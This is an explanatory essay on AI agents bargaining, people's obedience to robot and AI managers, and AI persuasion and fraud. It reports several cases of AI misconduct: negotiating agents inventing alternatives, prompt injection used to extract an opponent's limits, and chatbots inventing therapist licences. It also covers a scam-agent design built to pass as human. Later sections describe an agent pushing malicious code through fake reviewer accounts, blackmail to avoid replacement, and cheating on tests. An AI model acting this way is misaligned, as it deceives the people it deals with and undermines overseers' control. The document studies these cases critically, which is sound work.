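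In *Project Deal*, the agents never checked with the people they represented, and one bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned, though asking him would have taken seconds. Anthropic says that agents should not work this way outside an experiment. But constant questions would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out that demand for such agents depends on how users weigh the quality of decisions against the effort saved. A sensible rule might be to let the agent haggle alone within a price limit and ask before it commits to anything expensive, irreversible or outside its instructions.

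Keeping the user's reservation price secret is part of an agent's job, and the sellers that revealed theirs failed their owners. But making up an alternative to the deal is deception by the definitions of Akbulut and colleagues. GPT-o4-mini did this in 7% of negotiations in the house sale, compared with 3% for people. The customer's agent can decline to say how long she can wait, and it can turn down an offer she would have accepted, but it is lying if it tells the firm that she has another heater when she has none. An instruction to bargain patiently may push an agent from concealment to lying, so the owner should say which methods she permits as well as which result she wants.

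An agent can also make false statements without being told to deceive anyone. An agent in *Project Deal* was arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog when it apologised for its slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person writing online. This excuse was harmless, but a false detail about a used car's history would not be.

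People also disagree about whether an agent should care about the other side's result. NDTV Profit reports that cooperative agents in the book exchange sometimes accepted a less preferred book so that everyone would get one, which left their own owners worse off. Some owners would approve of such generosity. One participant in *Project Deal* wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and not a haggler, so for him a slightly worse price was part of a good outcome. But if a company builds this generosity into every agent without users knowing, a user who has hired an agent to get the best price may not get it, even if the market as a whole works better.

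The agent also needs some protection from the other side. In the MIT competition, one agent used prompt injection to extract its opponents' limits. According to Realtid, Anthropic is considering how to make agents suspicious enough of one another without making them "paranoid". An agent needs some suspicion to avoid being exploited, but too much may lead it to refuse good deals.

Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* lists, without choosing between them, three parties who might bear the loss if a deal goes wrong: the organisation that deployed the agent, the company that provides the AI and the person who wrote the agent's instructions. Anthropic has reportedly looked at having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Realtid compares this document to a power of attorney. It would help when an agent exceeds its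 limits, because the other side could check those limits before relying on the deal.

The document would not prevent a bad deal within its limits. Suppose the customer authorises up to £2,500 for the boiler, and the firm's agent tricks hers into revealing that figure and then charges £2,499. Her agent has obeyed the document but served her badly. If the firm's agent can read the price limit in the document, it may not even need the trick. An agent therefore needs a duty to seek a good price as well as a limit on its powers. *Project Swap*, as described by Realtid, notes that American stockbrokers must look for the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. It suggests that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

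### Help for poor bargainers, or an advantage for those who can pay

Michelle Vaccaro, one of the researchers behind the MIT competition, told the Financial Times that powerful models could give bargaining skill to people who have never been able to afford a representative. The results of *Project Deal* give this some support. If aggressive instructions gain nothing, a shy person with a good agent should do about as well as a natural haggler with the same one. An agent can also bargain where a person wouldn't bother. *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a column in The Business Times, describes an AI agent that offered to phone the columnist's internet provider and ask for a lower bill.

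Other evidence suggests that differences between people persist when agents bargain for them. Qian and colleagues describe a marketplace experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote the prompts for their agents. The results varied more than when people bargained directly. Someone who cannot explain what she wants, or sets her limit badly, may give her agent poor instructions. The interview in *Project Deal* may have reduced the problem, because Claude asked the questions and people only had to answer.

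Vaccaro also warned that the gap in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources. The ratings in *Project Deal* make this more worrying, since people who don't notice a loss have no reason to look for a better agent, and so competition would do little to improve the cheap agents.

If both sides upgrade, much of the price advantage disappears. By Anthropic's estimates, an Opus seller raises the price by $2.68 and an Opus buyer lowers it by $2.45, so the price with Opus on both sides is only about $0.23 higher than with Haiku on both. Both owners have paid for better agents, but the price has barely changed. This is the arms race between shoppers and businesses that The Business Times warns about. Not all of the money is wasted, because stronger agents also find more deals. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the strongest models achieved 98.9%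 of the possible joint gain before the cost of delay, compared with 91.0% for the weakest.

Businesses have more reason to pay for a better bargaining agent than their customers do. Suppose a better agent gains £2.50 on each sale. A firm that makes 10,000 sales a year earns an extra £25,000, which could pay for the best model and for tests of which patience setting works best on which customers. A customer who buys from the firm once gains only £2.50 from having an equally good agent. She would need an agent she could use for all her purchases, from a provider that earns its money from her rather than from the firms the agent bargains with.

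## When people obey or defer to an AI

People often do what a robot tells them, including things they would rather not do, but in most comparisons they obey a human more readily. A chatbot seldom has the power to give orders, but it influences people because they think it knows better. This influence is harder to guard against than an order, because someone who asks a chatbot to justify a wrong answer may get a more persuasive version of the same answer.

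### Orders from a robot

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers they were helping with a study of learning and asked them to give a man in another room stronger and stronger electric shocks when he made mistakes. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. According to The Psychologist, 26 of 40 volunteers in one version of the experiment went on to the highest level.

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) had a robot give the orders to 20 people and a professor give them to another 20. Ethical rules now limit such experiments to ten buttons, the last marked 150 volts. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*. The two who refused the professor stopped at buttons 7 and 9, and the two who refused the robot both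 stopped at button 8.

The tie is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if a robot were about 20 percentage points less effective than a professor, an experiment this small could produce equal results by chance. Ten presses also give people few opportunities to quit.

Some experiments test obedience with a boring task. In Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, participants changed the extensions of computer files, one after another. If someone paused for more than ten seconds, the supervisor urged them to go on. A similar experiment at the University of Manitoba lasted up to 80 minutes. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, the researchers told participants twice that they could stop at any time. The robot in that experiment was a small, childlike machine called Jim, and a hidden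 operator controlled what it said.

| Experiment | Obeyed a human | Obeyed a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated shocks, Poland | 90% | 90% |
| Renaming files, Poland | 75% | 63% |
| Renaming files, Manitoba | 86% | 46% |

The rates for renaming files don't show how well people worked, and someone can obey a robot but work slowly. SWPS University, where Maj and colleagues ran their experiment, reports that participants averaged 23 seconds per file and finished 355 files under the human, compared with 82 seconds and 224 files under the robot. These figures are hard to reconcile, because people working at less than a third of the speed for the same length of time would have finished about 100 files. A few people with very long pauses may have raised the average time.

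### The robot or the university behind it

Participants in these experiments had come to a university and agreed to help its researchers, so they may have obeyed the robot only because they saw it as acting for the researchers. The Manitoba team saw signs of this, as some people seemed to treat a person, rather than the robot, as the one in charge. Others assumed that the robot was malfunctioning when it asked for something odd.

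A follow-up in Manitoba gives this explanation some support. The researchers compared the small humanoid with a disc-shaped robot and a machine that looked like a computer server. The humanoid got 46% of people to finish, the disc 38% and the server 50%. If people had obeyed the humanoid because it seemed like a person, the server should have done worse. The groups were small, though, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

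The university cannot be the whole explanation, because it also backed the human experimenter, whom 86% of participants obeyed. Its backing seems to have given any supervisor some authority, and being human seems to have added more.

It is also unclear what kind of authority Milgram's experimenter had. *Authority*, an article that applies the philosopher Bocheński's theory to the experiment, examines whether the authority was epistemic (based on knowledge) or deontic (roughly, the authority to command). A participant might press the button because a scientist presumably knows that the shocks are safe, or because a scientist has the right to run his own experiment, and the button press looks the same in both cases.

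In a 2018 field study, Agrawal and Williams placed a robot at the exit of a building to act as a guard. About 60% of people followed its instructions, though nobody had told them it had any authority. Those who complied saw the robot as less aggressive than the others did, which suggests that they trusted it more than they feared it. But people may reasonably assume that a robot guarding a door belongs to the building's owner.

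The distinction matters little in practice for an AI system used at work, because the employer actually backs it. It matters more when a chatbot approaches a stranger, because that chatbot has no institution behind it unless it claims one.

### Helper or boss

In an experiment by Saunderson and his supervisor, Goldie Nejat, a robot helped 32 volunteers with tests of memory and attention and tried to persuade them to change their answers. Some volunteers dealt only with the robot, which acted as the experimenter. For the others, Saunderson was the experimenter and introduced the robot as a helper. University of Toronto Engineering reports that the robot was generally less persuasive as an authority than as a helper.

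This doesn't contradict the high obedience in the shock experiment. A person can press a button on command without believing anything, but a sensible person changes an answer only if they think the new one is better. A title gives a robot the right to instruct but doesn't make it more likely to be correct. The two roles also differed in that a human researcher vouched for the helper.

Saunderson suggests that people may not accept a robot as a legitimate boss, or may feel threatened by one. Men seemed to dislike the authoritative robot most, but with only 32 participants, the evidence for this is weak. A warm manner might make an AI's orders easier to accept if people feel threatened, but it won't help if they think the AI has no right to give orders. Saunderson and Nejat varied the robot's role but not its warmth, so their experiment can't show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers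 would need to test warm and plain versions of both the helper and the boss.

There is some evidence that humanlike features can make a machine boss less acceptable. In 2022, Yam and colleagues found that negative feedback from a robot felt more abusive when the robot was more humanlike.

### Instructions to treat someone unfairly

Four online experiments with 1,701 people tested whether people obey an unethical instruction more readily from a human or an AI. In the first, participants played a personnel officer who had to recommend a pay cut of up to $5,000 for an employee called Jamie Williams. After they had named a figure, their supervisor told them that Williams was a single parent, would probably miss more days than average and should therefore lose $4,151. The supervisor was either a senior specialist or an AI program called CompNet, and in both cases controlled the participant's own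 appraisals and promotions. Participants then gave a final figure. The researchers measured how far they had moved towards the instruction:

$$\text{adherence} = \frac{\text{final cut} - \text{first cut}}{\text{instructed cut} - \text{first cut}}$$

Average adherence was 0.31 with the human supervisor and 0.24 with the AI. Someone who first proposed cutting $1,000 from Williams would therefore raise the cut to about $1,977 for the human and $1,756 for the AI, which is $756 more than they first proposed.

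In two further experiments, the researchers varied how much of a mind the supervisor seemed to have. People obeyed an AI described as powerful and able to feel emotions no more than one without those abilities (0.27 for both). Obedience was 0.42 for a human known for empathy and foresight, but only 0.26 for a human who lacked them, about the same as for an AI. The drop in obedience when the boss was an AI was especially large among people who generally obey human bosses without question.

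The last experiment appeared to involve real money. Participants recommended a bonus for a partner, supposedly an unemployed single parent, and the supervisor then told them to give only 8 cents. Adherence was 0.40 with a human supervisor and 0.29 with an AI supervisor. However, participants expected a reward for predicting the partner's performance correctly, and the supervisor presented the 8 cents as a prediction. Some may have followed the instruction because they thought the prediction was accurate, which would be deference rather than obedience.

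Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that people follow an AI supervisor less than a human one even when it recommends behaving well. They attribute this to people worrying less about how an AI will judge them. That would also explain why people resist an AI's immoral orders, without their objecting on principle. It means that a company that replaced its managers with AI to prevent misconduct would also weaken the managers' good influence. Xu and colleagues also found that people complied more when the AI was more humanlike, which conflicts with the result for the AI that could supposedly feel.

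Slightly lower obedience to an AI than to a human manager also offers little protection if the AI can send an unfair instruction to ten thousand people and the manager has only ten subordinates.

### Lower pay without complaint

An AI manager's judgements may meet less resistance than its orders. For *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft, where 382 players had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and they earned 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents per attempt. An AI that followed rules based on human principles paid an average of 18 cents, yet its workers considered their treatment just as fair and stayed as motivated.

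Part of the explanation may be that few of these workers felt a loss. Most players (61%) had called themselves intermediate beforehand, and the AI gave that rating 88% of the time. It gave the lowest rating less often than the humans did. Much of the saving came from withholding top ratings that many workers hadn't expected to get, and nobody could see what the human managers paid.

That can't explain everything, because 31% of workers had called themselves advanced and the AI gave that rating only 1% of the time. Workers found a rating below their own estimate clearly unfair when it came from a human manager. When it came from the AI, their sense of fairness depended much less on whether the rating matched their estimate. Dong and colleagues suggest that people take less offence at a system that cannot intend disrespect. When a human manager gave the rating after seeing the AI's recommendation,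 workers were again sensitive to a mismatch.

Workers' motivation and sense of fairness fell under a second AI, which was trained on people's assessments of gameplay videos, paid only 11 cents and gave the lowest rating almost half the time. The workers couldn't talk to one another or to their managers, so real employees who compare payslips might object sooner.

### A language model in charge of a shop

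The managers in these experiments gave fixed instructions or ratings. A language model can also talk to its staff, and since April 2026 one has run a gift shop in San Francisco. The startup Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models and interviewed job applicants by phone, some of whom reportedly didn't know that they were talking to an AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?*

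Luna, an AI that managed a shop with three employees, was a lenient boss. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that it approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop, and answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". It also messaged staff late at night and posted one employee's salary where colleagues could see it. One employee reported having to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things. After four months the shop had lost $62,000.

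In August 2026 news outlets reported that Luna had fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had a smaller role in the decision than the headlines suggested. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* reports that Luna had written an attendance policy but did not consistently enforce it. When Andon Labs asked it to review the policy, Luna recommended a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after the company asked it to think harder about whether the employee suited the job. Humans then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that, according to the company, Luna had issued repeated warnings, which is hard to reconcile with the "no worries".

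Luna had a manager's title, but the power lay with the people who could question it until its answer changed. A less open company could press an AI for a different answer in private, then tell the employee that the AI had decided. Given how Dong's workers responded to low ratings, the employee might accept the decision more easily than one made by a human.

One shop with three employees and no human-run shop for comparison provides little evidence about language models as managers in general. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, also sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the startup. The employees' experience does show a practical limit on formal authority, because staff can hardly obey a boss that forgets its own rules and end up managing it instead.

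### Challenging an AI's answer

Companies that use language models for serious work usually have a person check the output. The check works only if that person can tell good answers from bad ones, but many reviewers begin by asking the model itself.

Kate Kellogg of MIT and colleagues at Harvard and the University of Warwick studied Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Stackpole (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244 in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*. Walsh gives 72 in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, but describes them as those who tried to check GPT-4's answers, so 244 may be everyone who took part. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and categorised the model's persuasive tactics.

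When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically defended it with more statistics and detail. If they pressed further, it apologised, praised them and promised to be thorough, but kept its conclusion. If they still objected, it used a wider mix of logical arguments, friendliness and claims to credibility. For example, it might tell a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" and then argue for the same brand as before.

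This seems to clash with the evidence that language models agree with users too readily. GPT-4 also flattered the consultants in its replies, but it didn't change its recommendation. If a model concedes or defends its answer regardless of whether the answer is right, both responses are equally bad for a reviewer.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 70 of them correct, and a reviewer asks it to justify each one. If it defends all 100, the reviewer has learned nothing, because each defended answer still has a 70% chance of being right. If it instead withdrew half of the 30 wrong answers and defended the rest, 70 of the remaining 85 would be right, or about 82%. The danger in the first case is that a fluent defence makes the reviewer more confident anyway, so the company gets a reviewer's approval of the answer but no better reason to believe it.

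Downes, a commentator on education technology, objects that the model dates from 2023, that the business case may have no correct answer, and that a student might also defend his own analysis against a professor. The model's age is a good reason not to assume that current models behave the same way. Whether the case had a correct answer matters for judging the harm, since a model should defend a sound recommendation. It matters less for the reviewer, who can't tell from the model's confidence whether the recommendation is sound.

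The logs record what GPT-4 wrote, so they can't be used alone to determine how often its tactics made someone drop a valid objection. They also don't separate the effect of the apologies and praise from that of the extra statistics. Warmth added little in other experiments, so the statistics may well have mattered more.

Kellogg and colleagues advise people to check facts outside the chat, and advise companies to have a separate model criticise the first model's output. Looking up a sales figure in the accounts is better than asking either model, because two models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

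### Claiming a licence

GPT-4 tried to earn the consultants' trust by showing its calculations. A chatbot can also claim a qualification it doesn't have. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that chatbots made by Instagram users claimed to be licensed therapists and, when asked for proof, invented licence numbers and training. That same year, the American Psychological Association warned US regulators about chatbots posing as therapists.

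Makers of such chatbots can fairly defend one that plays a doctor in a story by saying that users know it is a character. That defence doesn't cover a chatbot that gives an invented licence number when someone asks whether the therapist is real, because it is then giving a false answer to a sincere question outside the story.

A therapist's licence gives patients reasons for trust that don't depend on how convincing the therapist sounds. Somebody has tested the therapist's knowledge, the therapist has duties such as confidentiality, and a board can take the licence away. A chatbot that falsely claims a licence gains the same trust without any of these safeguards. The claim deceives the user, so it is what Akbulut and colleagues call a process harm, even if the advice is good. It may also lead someone in trouble to put off seeing a real therapist because they think they already have one.

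The heating assistant's remark about gas engineers is a milder version, in which the AI appeals to experts' authority instead of claiming to be an expert. A customer can ask an engineer whether the rule exists, but a false claim to hold a licence is harder to catch for someone who doesn't know that licensing boards keep public registers. Setting rules against such claims is up to legislators and app makers.

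### When deference is justified

Suppose the heating firm's AI sends an engineer to replace the customer's boiler. He thinks a new valve would fix it, but he replaces the boiler because the firm requires him to follow the system. He is obeying the AI, since his opinion hasn't changed. The customer, who knows nothing about boilers, defers to the AI by taking its word that hers is beyond repair. Her deference would be justified if she had good reason to think that the AI diagnoses boilers better than she or anyone else she could ask, and that it would tell her if a repair were enough.

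The second condition is easy to forget. The quiz scores from Liu and colleagues (70% alone, 82% with Claude arguing for the correct answer, 55% with it arguing for the wrong one) show how much it matters. If Claude argues for the correct answer in a share *h* of questions, talking to it pays only when

$$82h + 55(1-h) > 70$$

which means that *h* must be above about 56%. With an even split, people would average 68.5%, slightly worse than without help. Claude knew a great deal in both cases, and what decided whether people gained from listening was the side it had orders to argue. A firm's AI may diagnose boilers superbly and still recommend replacements because they earn more.

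People also need to notice when a generally reliable source has gone wrong. Science in Poland describes research on evacuating a burning building, in which a robot chose a dark room with no visible exit as the escape route and most people followed it. Following a guide through smoke is sensible for someone who doesn't know the building. But once the guide heads for a room with no visible exit, the person has evidence against following it, and deferring is no longer justified even if the robot is usually right.

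In ordinary conversations with a chatbot, people often lack the evidence that would justify deferring to it. They rarely learn how often it has been right on questions like theirs, and it sounds equally fluent on subjects it handles well and badly. Trusting it can also mean rejecting a better source, as when participants in the flood-budget experiment turned against the experts' recommendation. People can gather some evidence by first asking questions in the same field whose answers they already know. For example, a patient who has had diabetes for years can test a chatbot on diabetes before asking it about a new drug. A newly diagnosed patient knows too little to run this test and has more need of a doctor whose competence somebody else has checked.

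## Fraud with AI, and pressure from AI agents acting on their own

Criminals use language models every day to write the messages in romance scams, although people still choose the victims and take the money. AI agents have also deceived people without being told to. The best-documented case comes from a safety test whose conditions made deception more likely.

Fraud committed with AI is a different problem from pressure that an AI agent applies on its own. If the heating firm tells its assistant to invent a rule about old boilers, the firm is responsible for the lie and can stop it. If the firm only tells the assistant to sell as many boilers as possible and the assistant invents the rule to do so, nobody chose the lie and the firm may never learn of it. Some cases fall in between. Google DeepMind's researchers gave Gemini a covert goal and told it not to deceive people, but it sometimes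 used manipulative cues while pursuing the goal.

### How romance scammers use language models

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts someone by text for weeks, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia. Most of the workers were trafficking survivors whom criminal groups had forced to run the chats.

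The work has three stages. Operators first message large numbers of strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They then spend weeks building trust with daily messages and an invented life story. One survivor described being trained to give targets "emotional value". Finally, senior staff take over, show the victim false profits and press for larger deposits. In one Myanmar operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages.

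From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people interviewed in that period reported daily use of ChatGPT. Operators used it to translate, to rewrite rough drafts in a chosen style, and to draft replies from a victim's messages. The model therefore supplies fluent language and some of the emotional skill, while a person decides what to send. Some groups had begun using a model so that one worker could handle several victims at once, but nobody described an AI running a whole relationship. The insiders said trafficked labour still cost less than access to the models.

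The researchers found these workers through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the interviews can't show what share of all scams involve AI, but they do show that a model can increase the harm without being more persuasive than a person. If a worker who used to manage ten conversations can manage thirty, the operation can reach three times as many people even if each conversation is no more convincing.

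### Seven days with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a language model could build trust without a human operator. Twenty-two people, mostly from a university community, exchanged WhatsApp messages for a week with two partners they believed were human, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a university staff member with six hours of training, and the other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both followed plans based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversations platonic.

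The agent was designed to text like a person. It split its replies into short bursts, added typing errors and waited a few minutes before answering. It kept summaries of earlier days, and after a long silence it sent a light message if the participant seemed open to talking. When it made a mistake, such as forgetting a participant's name, an excuse like "Sorry, I am so forgetful today" was enough.

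At the end of the week, participants reported more emotional trust in the agent than in the human partner (p = 0.004), a stronger sense of connection with it (p = 0.020) and more trust in it overall (p = 0.007). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The agent also scored higher for reliability and on a scale of trust in online settings, but those differences could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.076 and 0.085).

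On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of them and the human partner 18%, or about ten people and four. Because everyone received both requests, the strength of this result depends on how many people agreed to only one:

- If the four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the agent's, six people agreed only to the agent's and none only to the human's. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time.
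- If nobody agreed to both, the split was ten to four, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

The percentages alone therefore don't show that the difference in compliance is reliable. Also, the agent always recommended a productivity app and the human always recommended a puzzle app, so some people may just have wanted the productivity app more.

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on fraud with generative AI, cites the 46% and 18% figures as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators. That overstates the evidence, because the human partners lacked the months of practice that real scammers have. Installing a free app is also much easier to agree to than sending someone your savings.

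The study is weak evidence that emotional skill matters more over a week than in a single conversation. Participants called the agent a good listener, and one described its company as "almost addictive". But they sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, so they spent much more of the week talking to it than to the human partner. They may have trusted it as much for its constant availability as for what it said. Researchers could test this by limiting the agent to the human partner's hours and reply times, much as Hackenburg and colleagues slowed down their AI debater.

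Once participants learned that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Participants may also have noticed oddities during the week but seen no reason to act on them, since the researchers had told them to expect people. One participant had asked whether the partner was using AI to write the messages, and believed the denial.

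The researchers told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to maintain a human persona, then asked in various ways whether they were AI. None admitted it in any of the 300 trials. Three tools for filtering harmful content also flagged some of 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations for innocent remarks, but identified none as scams. One of the tools, Llama Guard 3, did catch 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which rely on threats and urgency. The early messages in a romance scam are mostly kind, so they contain little that a filter checking one message at a time could detect.

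### What fraud totals can't show

Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. This figure cannot show how much more victims lost because of AI, since it includes money stolen without AI and part of the period came before language models became the main writing tool in the scam operations the researchers studied.

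Police figures based on victims' reports have a similar problem, because victims know how much money they lost but usually not who or what wrote the messages. Even the scammer might not have a clear answer if a worker drafted a message, a model translated it and the worker changed the ending. A rise in reported losses could also come from more scammers, more people using cryptocurrency or more victims coming forward.

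Victims can recognise a faked video call afterwards more easily than AI-written texts. Scam workers commonly described brief video calls in which software replaced the caller's face, and a victim who later discovers this has a reason to mention AI when reporting the scam. A count of reports that mention AI would therefore tend to include scams with fake faces and miss those with ordinary-looking AI-written texts. It might also include scams in which the victim suspected AI but a person wrote everything.

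Chat logs and software from a scam operation would be better evidence, but investigators rarely obtain them. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators are caught. Even with the logs, investigators would need to compare similar operations with and without AI to estimate how much AI added to the losses.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

A scammer can instruct a model to persuade, but models also use persuasive language without being told to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) turned 40 Reddit posts into questions and had language models play users who vented, argued or asked for advice. Five other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, replied to these simulated users. When the models had no instruction to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one of 40 persuasive techniques, compared with 63.4% of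 popular human comments on the same posts.

The gap is weaker evidence of manipulation than it seems, because the list of techniques is very broad. It includes logical argument, which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies, and encouragement. Telling a depressed student that more than 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode counts as social proof, though most people would call it reassurance. A long reply also has more room than a short comment to include at least one technique.

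The models adapted to emotional subjects, offering encouragement in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. Human commenters were more likely to appeal to negative emotions, and only they used threats. Since the users were simulated, the study can't show whether any of this changed what a person believed or did.

By contrast, the older *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) found that models tended to make short texts less persuasive when they paraphrased them without instructions about persuasion. The difference may come from the tasks, since people expect reasons when they ask for advice but not when they ask for a paraphrase.

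A model that argued for harmful claims without being asked would be more worrying. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested for this with Qwen2.5-7B, the small open model that the Tencent team had trained to comfort people. A simulated user expressed doubt about a claim, and the researchers checked whether the model tried to persuade the user that it was true. They tested the original model, a version fine-tuned on truthful arguments for harmless claims, and a version fine-tuned on the replies of a stereotypically evil character.

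| Type of claim | Original model | Trained on harmless persuasion | Trained on an evil character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Clearly harmful acts | 0% | 4% | 82% |

The middle column matters most in practice, because a company could easily train a sales assistant on honest sales arguments. The training data contained no conspiracy theories or deceptive arguments, yet the model became much more willing to argue for conspiracy theories. It may have learned to argue for any claim it is given, since each training example paired a claim with an argument in its favour. Such a model would argue for a conspiracy theory that a user mentioned, even without a preference for conspiracy theories.

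Chang and colleagues also tried steering vectors, which Kirk and colleagues used to adjust friendliness. Pushing the model towards evil, flattery or making things up did not reliably increase its attempts to persuade. Fine-tuning changes far more of a model than a steering vector does, which may explain the difference. The experiment covered one small model and counted attempts to persuade, not successes.

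### The student, the maintainer and the invented reviewer

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a computer security challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

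In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source program. Anyone can read such a program's code and propose changes, and volunteers called maintainers decide which changes to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, then wrote to them under invented identities to get its change approved.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, was the first to find the malicious code. According to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, which carries a Reuters interview with him, he came across the project while looking for work to show employers after more than 20 internship rejections. He posted a public warning. The agent replied that its code was harmless, then used a second account to contradict him.

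Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduces a part of AISI's technical report that summarises the agent's reasoning. The agent planned to post the second account's comment a few minutes after its own denial so that the support would look independent. The invented reviewer claimed to have checked the code and found nothing wrong. The agent then thanked this reviewer for the "independent verification".

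Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes the agent as writing "I don't think your warning is fair". She says the agent was addressing a maintainer, but Demir had given the public warning, so the line may have been meant for him. Some retellings merge the two people. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Demir warned the maintainer about the code, and the maintainer then refused to approve it.

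The agent's complaint about fairness was a mild appeal to guilt, but most of the pressure came from false agreement and false expertise. Two apparent developers told Demir that he had misread the code. Someone who could not read the code might well have believed the majority, but Demir could check it himself and stood by his warning. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters.

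AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but under the definition of process harm that Akbulut and colleagues use, the attempt still wronged the people it targeted. It also harmed Demir's public standing while the invented reviewer's comment went unchallenged. This was a real risk for him because he hoped to impress employers with his work on the site.

### What "desperate" means inside a model

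AISI's report describes what the agent did but doesn't fully explain why it turned to deception. One line of research looks for part of the answer in how a model represents emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a team at Anthropic, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a list of 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding". The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each word, in which a character felt that emotion. The researchers fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activations and calculated a vector for each emotion:

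$$v_{\text{desperate}} = \bar{a}_{\text{desperate}} - \bar{a}_{\text{all}}$$

Here the first average covers the stories about desperation and the second covers all the emotions. The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as a character and a plot. The team also removed patterns prominent in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors seem to capture more than emotional vocabulary. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, although the rest of the message stayed the same.

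Anthropic's summary of its research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a test in which the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed someone in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it.

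Other emotions had less obvious effects. Moderately strengthening "angry" increased blackmail, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, and Anthropic suggests this was because the model hesitated less.

Desperation did not always show in the model's writing. In programming tests that it could not pass honestly, strengthening its internal representation of "desperate" led to more cheating, sometimes with calm and methodical reasoning. Someone pressured by an agent therefore can't rely on its tone as a warning.

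None of this shows that the model feels desperate. The same vector becomes active when the model reads a desperate email from someone else or writes a story about a desperate character. Sofroniew and colleagues also found no sign of an emotional state that persists in the model's activity over time. They call these patterns "functional emotions" because they affect behaviour, but say the patterns do not imply subjective experience.

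The 22% figure doesn't measure how often Claude blackmails people in real life. It comes from a test in which the researchers invented the company, the threat of replacement, the secret and the deadline. They used an early version of the model that Anthropic never released, and the released version rarely behaves this way. The higher rates required direct changes to the model's activations, which ordinary users can't make.

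### Emotions or situations

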